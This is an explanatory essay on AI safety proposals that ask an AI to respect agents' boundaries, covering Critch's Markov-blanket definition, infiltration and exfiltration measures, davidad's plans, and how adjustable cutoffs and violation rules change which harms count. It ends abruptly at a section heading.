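# How adjustable definitions of an agent's boundary affect AI safety proposals

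## What do proposals to respect agents' boundaries ask an AI to do?

In AI safety research, an agent's boundary, or membrane, is the part of the world through which the agent's inside and its surroundings influence each other. Several researchers have proposed that AI systems should leave intact the boundaries of people and some other agents. The idea developed between 2022 and 2024, mostly in essays and comments on the forum LessWrong. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who studies the risks of advanced AI, supplied this definition. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, made the idea part of a plan for keeping powerful AI systems safe. Chris Lakin collected and explained their writing on it.

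Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives as examples of boundaries a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. Each separates a living system (Critch's broad term, which includes families and states) from its surroundings. He defines a boundary as a physical or mental layer whose existence is not merely a matter of the system's own opinion, so not every constraint or social convention counts. A cell membrane fits that description well. A fence fits less well, since most of what keeps neighbours out of a yard is law and manners, and a national border may have no physical layer for most of its length.

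Proposals ask an AI to respect boundaries rather than satisfy preferences because boundaries look easier to specify. An AI that tries to satisfy preferences must first infer them from behaviour, and preferences conflict, change over time and can be altered by persuasion, including the AI's own. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives the example of a bacterium, which one can respect by leaving its membrane alone, without a theory of what, if anything, it wants. Critch argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) that anyone can describe a boundary purely in terms of information and cause, and that beings with quite different values share those concepts. He therefore expects them to agree on boundaries more readily than on somebody's idiosyncratic wishes. In a January 2023 remark, which Lakin reproduces in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), davidad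 considered defending existing beings' boundaries a far less ambitious target than "human values", and a more natural one than corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it.

A human's skin is clearly easier to find than their utility function, but the contrast between boundaries and preferences can be exaggerated. Preferences are also facts about the world, and a program's goals are quite visible if they are written in readable source code.

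### Markov blankets and leakage

The formal tool is the Markov blanket, a concept from the statistics of networks of cause and effect. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin uses light as an example. A lamp affects the brain indirectly, through the eyes, so anyone who already knows exactly what the eyes (and the other senses, and the skin) are passing on learns nothing more about the brain's next state by looking at the lamp. In the other direction, a person's thoughts affect other people only through speech and movement. Others had applied the concept to agents before Critch. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes that active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of living things, also uses a Markov blanket to separate an agent from its environment.

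Real boundaries leak, so Critch needs a measure of how far a candidate falls short of a perfect blanket. He uses conditional mutual information, which has this definition:

I(X ; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once that person also learns Y. The difference is therefore the number of bits that Y reveals about X beyond what Z already reveals. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. If X is the inside, Y is the environment and Z is the boundary, the difference is the leakage, which is the information that passes between inside and outside without being carried by the boundary.

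For example, suppose the environment consists of two fair coin tosses, and the agent's input channel carries only the first. The inside records the first toss nine times in ten and the second toss one time in ten, and the record shows which toss it holds. Someone who knows the contents of the channel still lacks one bit of information, the result of the second toss. Looking at the inside reveals that result one time in ten and otherwise adds nothing. The remaining uncertainty falls on average from 1 bit to 0.9, so the leakage is 0.1 bit.

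Without the conditioning, the measure would be a full bit, because the record always reveals one toss or the other. The conditioning subtracts the 0.9 bit that came in through the proper channel. If the record does not show which toss it holds, the leakage drops to about 0.05 bit, even though the inside copies the second toss just as often, because an observer can no longer tell a leaked record from an ordinary one that looks the same.

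### Critch's definition

Critch divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts. V is the inside, which he calls the viscera. A is the active boundary, the features that the inside mainly controls, which one can read as the agent's actions. P is the passive boundary, the features that the environment mainly controls, which are the agent's perceptions. E is the environment, or everything else. Every detail of the world belongs to exactly one part, and the parts need not match regions of space. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) describe a similar division of the blanket into "sensory" and "active" variables in the literature around Friston's work.

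Scott Garrabrant, a researcher whose work formalises the line between an agent and its world, admired the definition but doubted this division. He thought some features of a boundary would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to apportion control and so place each feature on one side. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce a clean split but still questioned whether the resulting categories would be natural.

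In Critch's model, time moves in discrete steps, and the next state of the world depends only on the present one. Within a single step, the environment can change the passive boundary, and the passive boundary can change the inside, so an outside influence that respects the boundary takes two steps to reach the inside. A perfect boundary allows no direct influence from the environment on the inside or the active boundary, and none from the inside on the environment or the passive boundary. Critch measures departures from this ideal with two quantities. A prime marks the next time step.

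Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P), aggregated over time

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E), aggregated over time

An observer who knows the agent's current inside, action and input can forecast what the agent will think and do next. The formula for infiltration measures how much that forecast would improve if the observer also knew about the rest of the world. Any improvement means that something is reaching the agent without passing through its senses. Lakin's example is a virus in the air. In the coin example, the inside and the active boundary start out empty and the agent takes no action, so the 0.1 bit is the infiltration for one step.

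Exfiltration is the reverse of infiltration. It occurs when an observer who already knows the agent's action, input and surroundings could better predict what happens outside by also knowing the agent's thoughts. A device that read minds without waiting for anyone to speak would cause exfiltration, which is why Lakin connects it with privacy. The boundary is perfect when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

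Critch leaves open how to aggregate leaks across steps, mentioning an average, a discounted average and a maximum. The choice can change the result considerably. If ten bits leak in one step out of a hundred and none leak in the others, the average is 0.1 bits per step and the maximum is ten bits.

Critch wants to define living systems, and low leakage alone would also admit many objects that aren't alive. The definition therefore has four conditions: the system is part of the world; it has a boundary that approximately separates its inside from the rest of the world; the boundary divides into active and passive features; and the boundary and the inside together carry out a decision-making process that keeps all four conditions true. The fourth condition deliberately refers to itself. For example, a cell that repairs its membrane preserves its ability to keep repairing it. Critch's reason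 for including this condition is that such systems last longer than others and are therefore more common.

Critch makes the fourth condition precise with a "decision rule", which takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Because the environment is not an input, a decision rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If a rule describes the system well over a stretch of time, then the boundary stayed mostly intact during that time and the system's own choices did not destroy the pattern the rule describes. A rule can describe foolish behaviour as accurately as wise behaviour. Critch sets a matching condition on the environment, which has to stay hospitable enough for the system to continue.

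The formal test seems looser than the verbal description. A sealed flask on a shelf, for example, fits the rule "stay as you are" very well until somebody breaks the flask. People therefore have to specify whose boundaries deserve protection, because the mathematics does not determine this. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Lakin, davidad confirmed that he mainly means human boundaries, and to some degree those of animals, plants and perhaps institutions.

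Critch also uses decision rules to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex acts in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then the DNA crosses a boundary without violating it.

### Three uses of a boundary

Defining an agent's boundary does not determine what an AI should do about it. Researchers have used boundaries in three ways, which would produce quite different AI systems.

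One use of boundaries is to prohibit certain conduct by the AI itself. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) describes a plan in which people, with help from AI tools, build a mathematical model of the world that they can understand. An AI then searches for a course of action within that model. Before anyone deploys the result, a checking program must establish with high confidence that certain features of the future will stay close to zero. davidad conjectures that there is a set of such features, understandable to humans, that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if they stayed near zero. He calls this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions), and he credits his optimism about it largely to Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries.

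Lakin's short answer is that an AI breaks the prohibition by infiltrating a human's Markov blanket. davidad gave a more careful definition in a comment on Lakin's essay. It compares a simplified model of a person, in which outside influence arrives only through the boundary, with the best model that has the same parts but lets influence cross anywhere. An AI pierces the boundary if its action makes the simplified model predict worse, relative to the other model, than it would have without that action. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary, because it arrives through hearing, which the simplified model includes as a route for influence, but a sound violent enough to damage the body does. Because this definition counts only the difference an AI's action makes, an AI that has a cure and withholds it has not pierced the boundary.

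Consent complicates matters here, as it did for the paramecia. davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that protected boundaries too strictly would prevent the operation, so he concludes that the theory needs "boundary protocols", procedures by which people can permit a crossing. He attributes this larger vision to Critch and says he does not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

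A second use has the AI minimise boundary violations, whoever commits them. In August 2022 davidad proposed a "night-watchman" AI in a series of tweets that Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023). The name comes from political philosophy, where the night-watchman state of Nozick's *Side constraints* protects its citizens from violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does little else. davidad's AI would be powerful enough to keep everyone else and their AI systems from going to war, and would otherwise leave them alone. He acknowledged that everything would then depend on the watchman never failing.

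He also gave the watchman a scoring rule. On the natural reading, each citizen gets one mark for boundary violations and another for lack of basic natural resources, with zero as the best mark and negative numbers for anything worse. The watchman's score is the lowest mark that any citizen has. If three citizens' lowest marks are −1, −1 and −4, the score is −4, and only helping the third citizen can raise it. This protects the worst-off person, because benefits to everyone else can't make up for that person's low mark. But if one citizen is at −4 and a million are at 0, the watchman can raise the score by moving all of them to −3, even though a million people would suffer a serious violation.

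A prohibition would forbid the AI to inflict those violations, whatever the benefit. The two uses also differ when someone else is the wrongdoer. If one person is about to stab another, an AI under a prohibition only has to avoid taking part, while a night-watchman has to prevent the stabbing, perhaps by seizing the attacker's arm. davidad later wrote that a watchman should perhaps only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Lakin, who otherwise supports the programme, disagreed with having an AI minimise violations.

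The remaining use comes from game theory and treats the boundary as a norm on which agents converge. Critch began from a gap in bargaining theory. Standard solutions to a bargaining problem depend on what each party receives if the talks collapse, called the disagreement point. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, value each unit equally, and would each have 3 if they walked away. The usual solution, due to John Nash, gives each party its fallback plus half of what is left over, so each gets 5. If one party threatens to raid the other's home, cutting the victim's fallback to 1, the division becomes 6 and 4 in favor of the party making the threat. The theory itself provides no reason to treat the original fallbacks as the right ones.

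Nash saw that the parties' fallbacks depend on what happens during the negotiation. Critch suggests that boundaries hold these fallbacks fixed. People can walk away from a deal because they have a home to go to and others generally leave it alone. To find the proper disagreement point, meaning the fallbacks if no deal is reached, he would first ask whether a strong physical boundary protects each party. If not, he would ask whether a social convention does. If neither does, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what positions they would occupy. He conjectures that such norms tend to emerge wherever living systems have to share a world. An AI that took part in such a norm would respect human boundaries as one party among others, and could expect others to respect its own.

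### How much the proposals promise

davidad's aim is narrower than what people usually mean by AI alignment, which is an AI that pursues the things people value. He wants a stop-gap that carries the world through what he calls the acute risk period, while powerful AI could still cause a catastrophe, and leaves the harder philosophy for later. Lakin describes the result as an "MVP morality", after the software industry's term for a minimum viable product. The limits are quite concrete. According to an explanation of davidad's plan that Lakin quotes, the approach could help to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not deaths from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the Markov blanket. davidad also agreed with Lakin that clean air, clean water and a small number of other necessities would need goals of their own.

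In March 2024 davidad marked his 2022 plan as largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme he had designed for ARIA, a British government research funder. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists davidad as a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann describes its original goal as useful AI with mathematical safety guarantees in settings where failure has serious consequences.

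Somebody has to be able to locate a boundary, whether it serves as a prohibition, a quantity or a norm. Lakin suggests that an AI might locate boundaries through causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring cause and effect from data. The support for this is slim. Lakin recalls that a researcher in that field replied roughly "yeah possibly" when asked about the idea.

The AI must also recognise a boundary violation when one occurs. A reader of Lakin's essay gave the example of a cell, which often admits viruses in the same way it admits nutrients. The reader asked why only the virus counts as a violation if nobody may appeal to the cell's preferences. Critch would presumably reply that the virus soon destroys the cell's decision rule, while the nutrients sustain it. That may well be right, but it requires predicting what something will do once inside, which can't be done by counting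 the bits that cross the boundary at the moment of entry.

Observers also have to agree on where the boundary lies and what has crossed it. Critch hopes that information theory will secure this agreement, since bits are the same for everyone. But mutual information is relative to a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, so two observers with different expectations can compute different leakage for the same boundary. Norms depend most obviously on agreement, but prohibitions do too, because the rule has to refer to the same boundary for the engineers who write it, the AI that follows it and the people it protects.

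Finally, these proposals depend on an agent being mostly safe while its boundary stays intact. Lakin hopes that, for each being humanity values, it may be possible to agree on a minimal membrane such that, while the membrane holds, the being largely stays safe and controls what lies within. Lakin claims only that this captures a good part of safety, and asks readers for examples of harm that leaves the membrane intact.

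## Why does a usable definition of a boundary need an adjustable setting?

If an exact Markov blanket surrounded each person, nobody would have to decide how much leakage to tolerate. A person's boundary would be the smallest set of variables that brings the leakage to zero, and people starting from the same facts would usually arrive at the same set. Beck and Ramstead (2025) define a blanket this way in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. The definition works well for small causal diagrams but much less well for living things, which are rarely so neatly separated from their surroundings.

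### How scarce exact blankets are

An intact physical barrier is not necessarily a Markov blanket. Suppose two flatmates talked over breakfast and now sit silently in separate rooms. An observer who knows everything the first flatmate's eyes, ears and skin are registering now can still learn about her thoughts by examining the second flatmate, because both remember the conversation. The words reached her through her senses, but her senses no longer carry any trace of them.

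*Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) argues that living systems are coupled to their environments so pervasively that Markov blankets become "highly unusual". The intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, whereas living systems act on their surroundings, which act back on them, and keep using energy instead of settling into equilibrium. The argument rests partly on *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), which examined the simplest systems to which Friston's theory could apply, governed by linear equations with weak connections and some noise. Only a very narrow range of parameters produced a blanket, and the blanket required a symmetry between perception and action that organisms seldom have.

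*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) simulated two nonlinear systems, which did no better. Each had six variables, wired so that inside and outside could influence each other only through the variables between them. The first was a linked pair of Lorenz systems, which are sets of equations that produce chaotic motion. Earlier researchers had found a blanket there after approximating the statistics with a bell curve, but ten million simulated trajectories showed that the inside and outside remained dependent. The second was a network of six two-valued units that push one another towards one value or the other. The leakage was exactly zero when the two units in every pair pushed each other equally hard, but otherwise it was positive and tended to grow as the network moved further from equilibrium.

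Defenders of Friston's theory have stressed that six variables are very few. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accept that sparse wiring does not guarantee a blanket, and work out when it does produce one in systems whose long-run statistics follow a bell curve. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further, claiming that the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as sparsely connected systems grow, so blankets would be rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large ones. Aguilera and colleagues still regarded the appeal to size as speculation when they published their simulations.

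Critch's definition avoids much of this dispute because it compares one moment with the next. The first flatmate's memory of breakfast is already part of her inside, so examining the second flatmate does not improve a forecast of what the first will think next. If the environment never acts directly on the inside or the active boundary within a single step, infiltration is exactly zero, however closely the two sides resemble each other. Beck and Ramstead similarly point out that a system with no direct influence between inside and outside has a blanket over its whole path through time, but generally not in its long-run statistics at a single moment.

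Critch's measure reaches zero only if the inside and outside of a boundary have no direct influence on each other. A boundary consisting of the sense organs doesn't meet this condition. Radiation from outside damages cells that no sense organ monitors, and, as Lakin observes in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a person's brain waves spread outward into the surrounding fields whether or not the person speaks.

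If the tolerance were zero, breathing near someone would violate their boundary. The carbon dioxide in one person's breath enters another's blood through the lungs and changes its chemistry very slightly. An observer who knew only what the second person saw, heard and felt could predict that chemistry a little better by also knowing who else was in the room. davidad's more careful test is whether an AI's action makes a simplified model of a person predict less accurately. It has the same problem because it sets no minimum for the loss of accuracy. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked whether the carbon dioxide in a breath is acceptable, then a little ethanol, then a lot, and could not think of a compelling rule that covered all three.

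No one could confirm that a leakage was exactly zero, either. When Aguilera and colleagues completely disconnected their two Lorenz systems, their estimate of the leakage was still slightly above zero, because any finite sample contains accidental patterns. An engineer who wanted to forbid every leak would still need to decide how large a reading to ignore.

### Thicker boundaries leak less

Including more of the surroundings in the boundary can reduce leakage. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, measured this trade-off in a simulated chemical reaction whose spots grow, divide, compete for food and die. He summarised each spot's inside by the average concentration in its core, and its outside by the average in a ring beyond it. He then calculated how much an observer who knew the state of the boundary could still learn about either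 average from the other.

The leakage was about 0.25 bit when the boundary was only the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge. Adding a band of the surrounding fluid 8 pixels wide cut it to 0.13 bit, and a 16-pixel band cut it to 0.05 bit. With a 24-pixel band, it was indistinguishable from zero. But the spots have a radius of only about 21 pixels, so a 24-pixel band around a round spot covers more than three times the spot's area.

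Pearson then repeated the measurement on disks of the same size that contained no spot. A band of 16 pixels was enough to screen those. Low leakage behind a thick band therefore results from influence spreading only gradually through the fluid, and does not show that anything alive is inside. Unlike Critch's infiltration, his figures compare inside and outside at the same instant. His outer ring also moved outward as the band widened, so distance accounts for some of the fall in leakage.

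A similar construction works around a person in physical space. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If each time step lasts a nanosecond, a shell of space slightly thicker than that around the person already contains whatever could reach them in the next step. When the shell's description includes every particle and field, infiltration is zero. This blanket is exact, but one could draw it just as easily around empty air, and a bullet about to hit the person counts as part of their boundary.

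### How a boundary can absorb the world

Critch's formulas set no limit to this growth. Take any variable X in the environment, such as the state of a lamp, and reclassify it as part of the passive boundary. Call the rest of the environment E₀. The chain rule, a standard identity for mutual information, splits the original infiltration for one time step into two terms:

I(V′, A′ ; E₀, X | V, A, P) = I(V′, A′ ; X | V, A, P) + I(V′, A′ ; E₀ | V, A, P, X)

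The left side is the infiltration before the change, and the last term is the infiltration after it. The middle term is the information the lamp alone gave about the agent's next state. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so moving X into the boundary lowers infiltration or leaves it unchanged. The move does not affect exfiltration, I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E), because the environment and the passive boundary appear in that formula only together, and together they still contain the same variables.

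Moving a variable from the inside to the active boundary can likewise only lower exfiltration, and it leaves infiltration unchanged. Repeating both moves eventually empties the environment and the inside, so nothing is left to leak in or out and both quantities are zero. The result is a trivial boundary that covers the whole world and leaves no agent. This happens whether one averages the leaks over time or takes their maximum, because neither move increases either leak at any time step. Assigning the whole world to the inside, or to the environment, also makes both quantities zero.

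In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch informally requires that the environment mainly control the passive features and the inside mainly control the active ones. This rules out the final stage of the collapse, where the environment is empty and so controls nothing, but not the earlier stages. The rest of the world controls a lamp more than its owner's internal organs do, so the lamp qualifies as a passive feature, and so do the wiring, the street and the power station. The Shapley value would only sort features already in the boundary into active and passive, without determining whether they should be in the boundary.

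His requirement that the agent follow a self-perpetuating decision rule does little more to exclude the power station from a person's boundary. The formal test is only how accurately some rule predicts what the agent does next, so it doesn't matter that the person does nothing to keep the power station running. Adding variables to the passive boundary gives the rule more information, so the best available rule predicts at least as well as before.

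### Choosing by cutoff or by size penalty

Someone therefore has to stop the boundary from growing. One way is to set a cutoff, ε, and choose the smallest boundary whose leakage is at most ε. Another is to set a size penalty, λ, and choose the boundary that minimizes leakage plus λ times the number of variables. Critch asks for approximate separation but doesn't specify either number.

An invented example shows how much the settings matter. Suppose there are four candidates for a person's passive boundary, each containing the one before. The smallest consists of the senses. The next adds the skin, the third adds clothes and a phone, and the largest adds the household. A candidate's size is the number of variables it contains, and leakage here means infiltration.

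| Passive boundary | Size | Leakage (bits) | Selected if λ is | Selected if ε is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | 2 | 0.40 | above 0.10 | 0.40 or more |
| Senses and skin | 5 | 0.10 | between 0.0175 and 0.10 | from 0.10 to just under 0.40 |
| Senses, skin, clothes and phone | 9 | 0.03 | between about 0.0023 and 0.0175 | from 0.03 to just under 0.10 |
| All of these and the household | 20 | 0.005 | below about 0.0023 | from 0.005 to just under 0.03 |

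The switching points for λ, the penalty per variable, come from comparing neighbouring rows. Adding the skin removes 0.30 bit of leakage but adds three variables, so it is worthwhile if λ is below 0.10 bit. Adding clothes and phone removes another 0.07 bit with four more variables, which gives a switching point of 0.0175 bit. Adding the household removes 0.025 bit with eleven more, which gives about 0.0023 bit.

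At λ = 0.05, the total is 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35 for the boundary at the skin and 0.48 for the one that includes clothes and phone, so the person's boundary ends at the skin. At λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.15 and 0.12, so the boundary now includes the clothes and phone, although nothing about the person has changed. When λ is zero, the household always has the lowest total of these candidates, but any larger candidate that leaked even slightly less would replace it.

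The two methods can also differ on whether a boundary exists at all. If the cutoff is 0.001 bit, none of the four candidates qualifies, and a system using that cutoff would conclude that the person has no boundary. A size penalty always selects a candidate, even when all of them leak badly.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm includes a less obvious version of the penalty. It observes many small components and labels each one as inside, boundary or environment, revising the labels as objects move. To choose the division that makes the overall dynamics simplest, it uses Bayesian statistics, which favour simple explanations unless the data justify a complicated one. In tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell. Nobody has to draw the boundary by hand, which is an advantage because there are more than a trillion ways to sort even twenty variables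 into Critch's four parts. But people still choose the penalty, though less directly, because how strongly the method favours simplicity depends on the model's assumptions and the amount of data.

### Settings behind the leakage figures

The sizes and leakages in the table were taken as given, but in practice they depend on four further settings: the choice of variables, the length of a time step, the method of combining leaks over time, and the assumed distribution of histories.

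First, the choice of variables affects size. The example counted the skin as three variables, but an engineer with a finer map might divide it into thirty patches without changing the leakage. Adding the skin would then be an improvement only if λ were below 0.01, and even then the boundary with clothes and phone would do better, so the boundary that ends at the skin would never be chosen. As λ fell, the choice would change directly from the senses to clothes and phone, at a λ of about 0.011. Measuring size by the boundary's total uncertainty in bits would avoid this problem, because splitting a variable doesn't change the total, but that total depends on assumed probabilities.

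Leakage also depends on which variables describe the boundary, and a poor choice can be worse than leaving the boundary out. Pearson described the edge of the same spots in two ways. When he ignored the edge, a spot's inside and outside shared about 0.11 bit. Knowing the concentrations at the edge lowered this by about a fifth, while knowing the flow across the edge raised it by 73 per cent. Flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so someone who knows the flow and the concentration on one side can work out something about the other.

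The length of a time step seems to matter a good deal, though Critch thought a parameter for it was not crucial and could wait for later work. Suppose a step lasts one minute, and during that minute a friend tells you the time. At the start of the step, there is no trace of the remark in your senses or your mind. By the end it is in your mind, so under the formula it counts as infiltration. Steps of a few milliseconds avoid this, because the sound is in the ear at one step and reaches the brain at a later one. But short steps also make slow leaks look small. A leak of one bit an hour is less than a millionth of a bit per millisecond, so a cutoff means little unless the step length is stated. davidad calls the single clock in Critch's model "clearly inadequate" and would prefer to record only the causal order of events.

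The method of combining leaks matters too, since an average can make a brief, severe leak look negligible.

The assumed distribution of histories is easier to overlook, but it can determine whether a boundary passes the cutoff. Suppose an odourless gas makes a person faint at the next time step whenever it is present, and nothing else in the environment affects them directly. The senses give no warning, so the infiltration in each step equals the uncertainty about whether the gas is there. That is about 0.011 bit if the gas is present one time in a thousand, and about 0.081 bit if it is present one time in a hundred. With a cutoff of 0.05 bit, the senses count as this person's boundary only under the first assumption, although the gas and the body are the same in both cases.

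At the extreme, an observer who is certain of the entire course of history finds no leakage anywhere, because their forecasts cannot improve, so every way of dividing the world counts as perfect. An observer who considers only histories in which little happens to the person will find many good boundaries for much the same reason. Probabilities taken from past records would be a poor guide if an AI could release the gas at will, because the AI's conduct would determine how often the gas appeared.

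### Two rules that respond in opposite ways

Once someone has chosen a boundary, an AI still needs a rule for what counts as violating it. Papers use two such rules, often without distinguishing them. Under an entry rule, an act is a violation if it changes anything in the protected region (the inside and the boundary) without consent. Under a bypass rule, an act is a violation if it reaches the inside by a route other than the passive boundary.

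Lakin uses both kinds of rule. He defines a violation as infiltration, which is a bypass rule. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes safety as the preservation of membranes, which is closer to an entry rule. When asked there whether destroying someone's food supply would pierce their membrane, Lakin answered that it depends how far out the membranes go, and that they might extend to property.

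davidad's account of piercing is mostly a bypass rule, since it contrasts the usual flow of information through the senses with every other flow. Yet his reason for leaving cancer out of the plan, as *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes it, is that a cure would conflict with boundary preservation. That objection makes sense under an entry rule. Under a bypass rule, a drug that reached the tumour through a permitted channel would violate nothing.

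The difference matters because enlarging the boundary has opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose the passive boundary consists only of the senses, and someone then adds the skin. If a prankster draws on a sleeping stranger's back and the ink washes off before the stranger notices, the entry rule permits this while the skin belongs to the environment but forbids it once the skin is part of the boundary. If a poisoner smears a toxin on the stranger's arm and it soaks into the blood, this violates the bypass rule while the boundary consists only of the senses, because the toxin bypasses them. Once the skin is part of the passive boundary, the poisoning is no longer a violation, because the toxin enters through a permitted channel.

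In general, moving a variable from the environment into the passive boundary enlarges the protected region, which can only add violations under the entry rule. It also opens another permitted route to the inside, which can only remove violations under the bypass rule. In the four-region example, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 brings the household into the boundary. The entry rule would then forbid an AI to let carbon monoxide into the house, even before anyone breathed it. Under the bypass rule, the air in the house would be a permitted channel, so the same AI could fill the house with the gas. A cautious engineer therefore needs to know which rule the AI will follow before deciding whether to make the boundary larger or smaller.

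Neither rule works without qualification. Every spoken word moves the listener's eardrums, which belong to the boundary, so a strict entry rule forbids conversation unless the listener has consented. One commenter on Lakin's essay imagined an agent that declares its entire state to be its membrane. Other agents would have to pierce that membrane constantly, so whether an action was allowed would depend on implicit agreements and not on the membrane. The bypass rule, by contrast, can be too permissive. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* remarked that the rule offers little comfort if an attacker can still hijack you through the channels you have left open.

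davidad's remedy is to attach "operating conditions" to the boundary. A channel is then permitted only within its normal range, which is why a deafening sound counts as piercing, and a toxin on the skin presumably would too. This repairs the case of the poisoner. It also requires a normal range for every variable in the boundary, and someone has to decide how wide each range should be.

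## Which harms does a narrow boundary miss, and which ordinary acts does a wide one forbid?

Whichever rule an AI follows, someone has to decide how far the boundary extends. A critic commenting on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* argued that no decision would work. The critic suspected that, for any definition of a membrane, one could easily name ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it. Enlarging the membrane, in the extreme case to the agent's "entire state", could close those gaps, but everyone's membranes would then overlap, and only implied consent would determine what anyone may do.

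The critic later explained that "state" meant one of the fifty United States. Another commenter had taken it to mean all the information stored in the agent, and the critic agreed that nobody had shown that version to be absurd. The territorial version is certainly absurd, because if every resident of Ohio claimed all of Ohio as part of their membrane, moving a chair there would change something inside nearly twelve million membranes.

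Milder overlaps are common. In a block of twenty flats with one resident each, every resident's boundary might include the shared stairwell. Under the entry rule, a resident who walks downstairs changes something in nineteen other people's protected regions. The residents accept this, so it is their understanding with one another that makes it permissible, much as the critic predicted. But the boundary is still useful for determining whose consent matters. A resident who wants to paint the stairwell has to ask the other nineteen but not the people across the street.

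### Seven test cases

Another reader of Lakin's essay asked about seven acts, and davidad judged each by his test of whether it makes a simplified model of the person predict less accurately. The table compares his verdicts with what the entry rule and the bypass rule imply as the boundary widens from the senses to the skin, the phone and the household. The entry rule here exempts ordinary sights and sounds, because otherwise it would forbid almost anything a person notices.

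| Act | davidad: is it a violation? | Entry rule | Bypass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | No, at any size | No, at any size |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Yes, once the boundary reaches the food | No, at any size |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | No, at any size | No, at any size |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | Yes, once the boundary includes the house | No, at any size (air supply aside) |
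| Giving someone free food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | Only if left unasked in a house that the boundary includes | Only if the boundary leaves out the gut |
| Offering a bad trade that an advert has just primed someone to accept | Definitely not | No, because the person agrees to it | No, at any size |
| Showing the person that advert | Maybe | Only if sent unasked to a phone that the boundary includes | No, at any size |

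The boundary's size affects four of the seven answers under the entry rule, but only one, the gift of food, under the bypass rule. Nutrients pass into the blood without the tongue fully registering them, so serving someone lunch violates the bypass rule if the boundary includes only the senses, but not if it also includes the gut. The bypass rule therefore reverses the critic's dilemma, since narrow boundaries forbid ordinary acts and wide ones miss harms such as filling a house with gas.

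davidad's verdict on the concrete doesn't quite match either rule. His reason is that the simplified model treats people as able to reach nearby streets by walking, so it predicts badly once someone has sealed them in. He added that if a person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete causes no additional error. A prisoner would thus have less protection than a free person against the same act.

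That reasoning could also apply to food. People can ordinarily get something to eat by walking to a shop, and a model that included this ability would predict badly if someone destroyed every source of food. Yet davidad considers destroying food almost surely not a violation. The two cases differ only if the simplified model covers walking to the street but not what people can usually do there. So whoever builds the model can change which acts count as violations without moving the boundary.

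Lakin thought the concrete case depended on how much of the law the membrane included. Similarly, he would rather deal with food by extending the membrane to property, but a reader objected that the food most people rely on belongs to a farmer. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) raised the same problem, pointing out that emptying the local supermarkets would starve a person without touching their boundary, and that blocking out the sun would do the same to humanity. The reply was that the first act probably violates the farmer's boundary, and the second might violate the boundaries of the people it kills.

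Relying on the farmer's boundary seems fragile. If an AI bought the entire harvest at prices that every farmer accepted, it would violate nobody's property, but people would still starve. davidad's answer is more robust because he would add a few positive goals to the prohibitions, including clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. An AI with those goals would have to leave people enough to eat, no matter who owned the food.

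Davidad's test ignores omissions, so withholding a cure doesn't count as a violation, whatever the size of the boundary. A reader asked whether he was sure of this even when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. The answer depends on what the AI is for. An AI that is only prohibited from violating boundaries may withhold the cure, but a night-watchman AI that minimises violations would have to provide it if the disease came from outside the boundary, as an infection does.

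### Welcome visitors and minor trespasses

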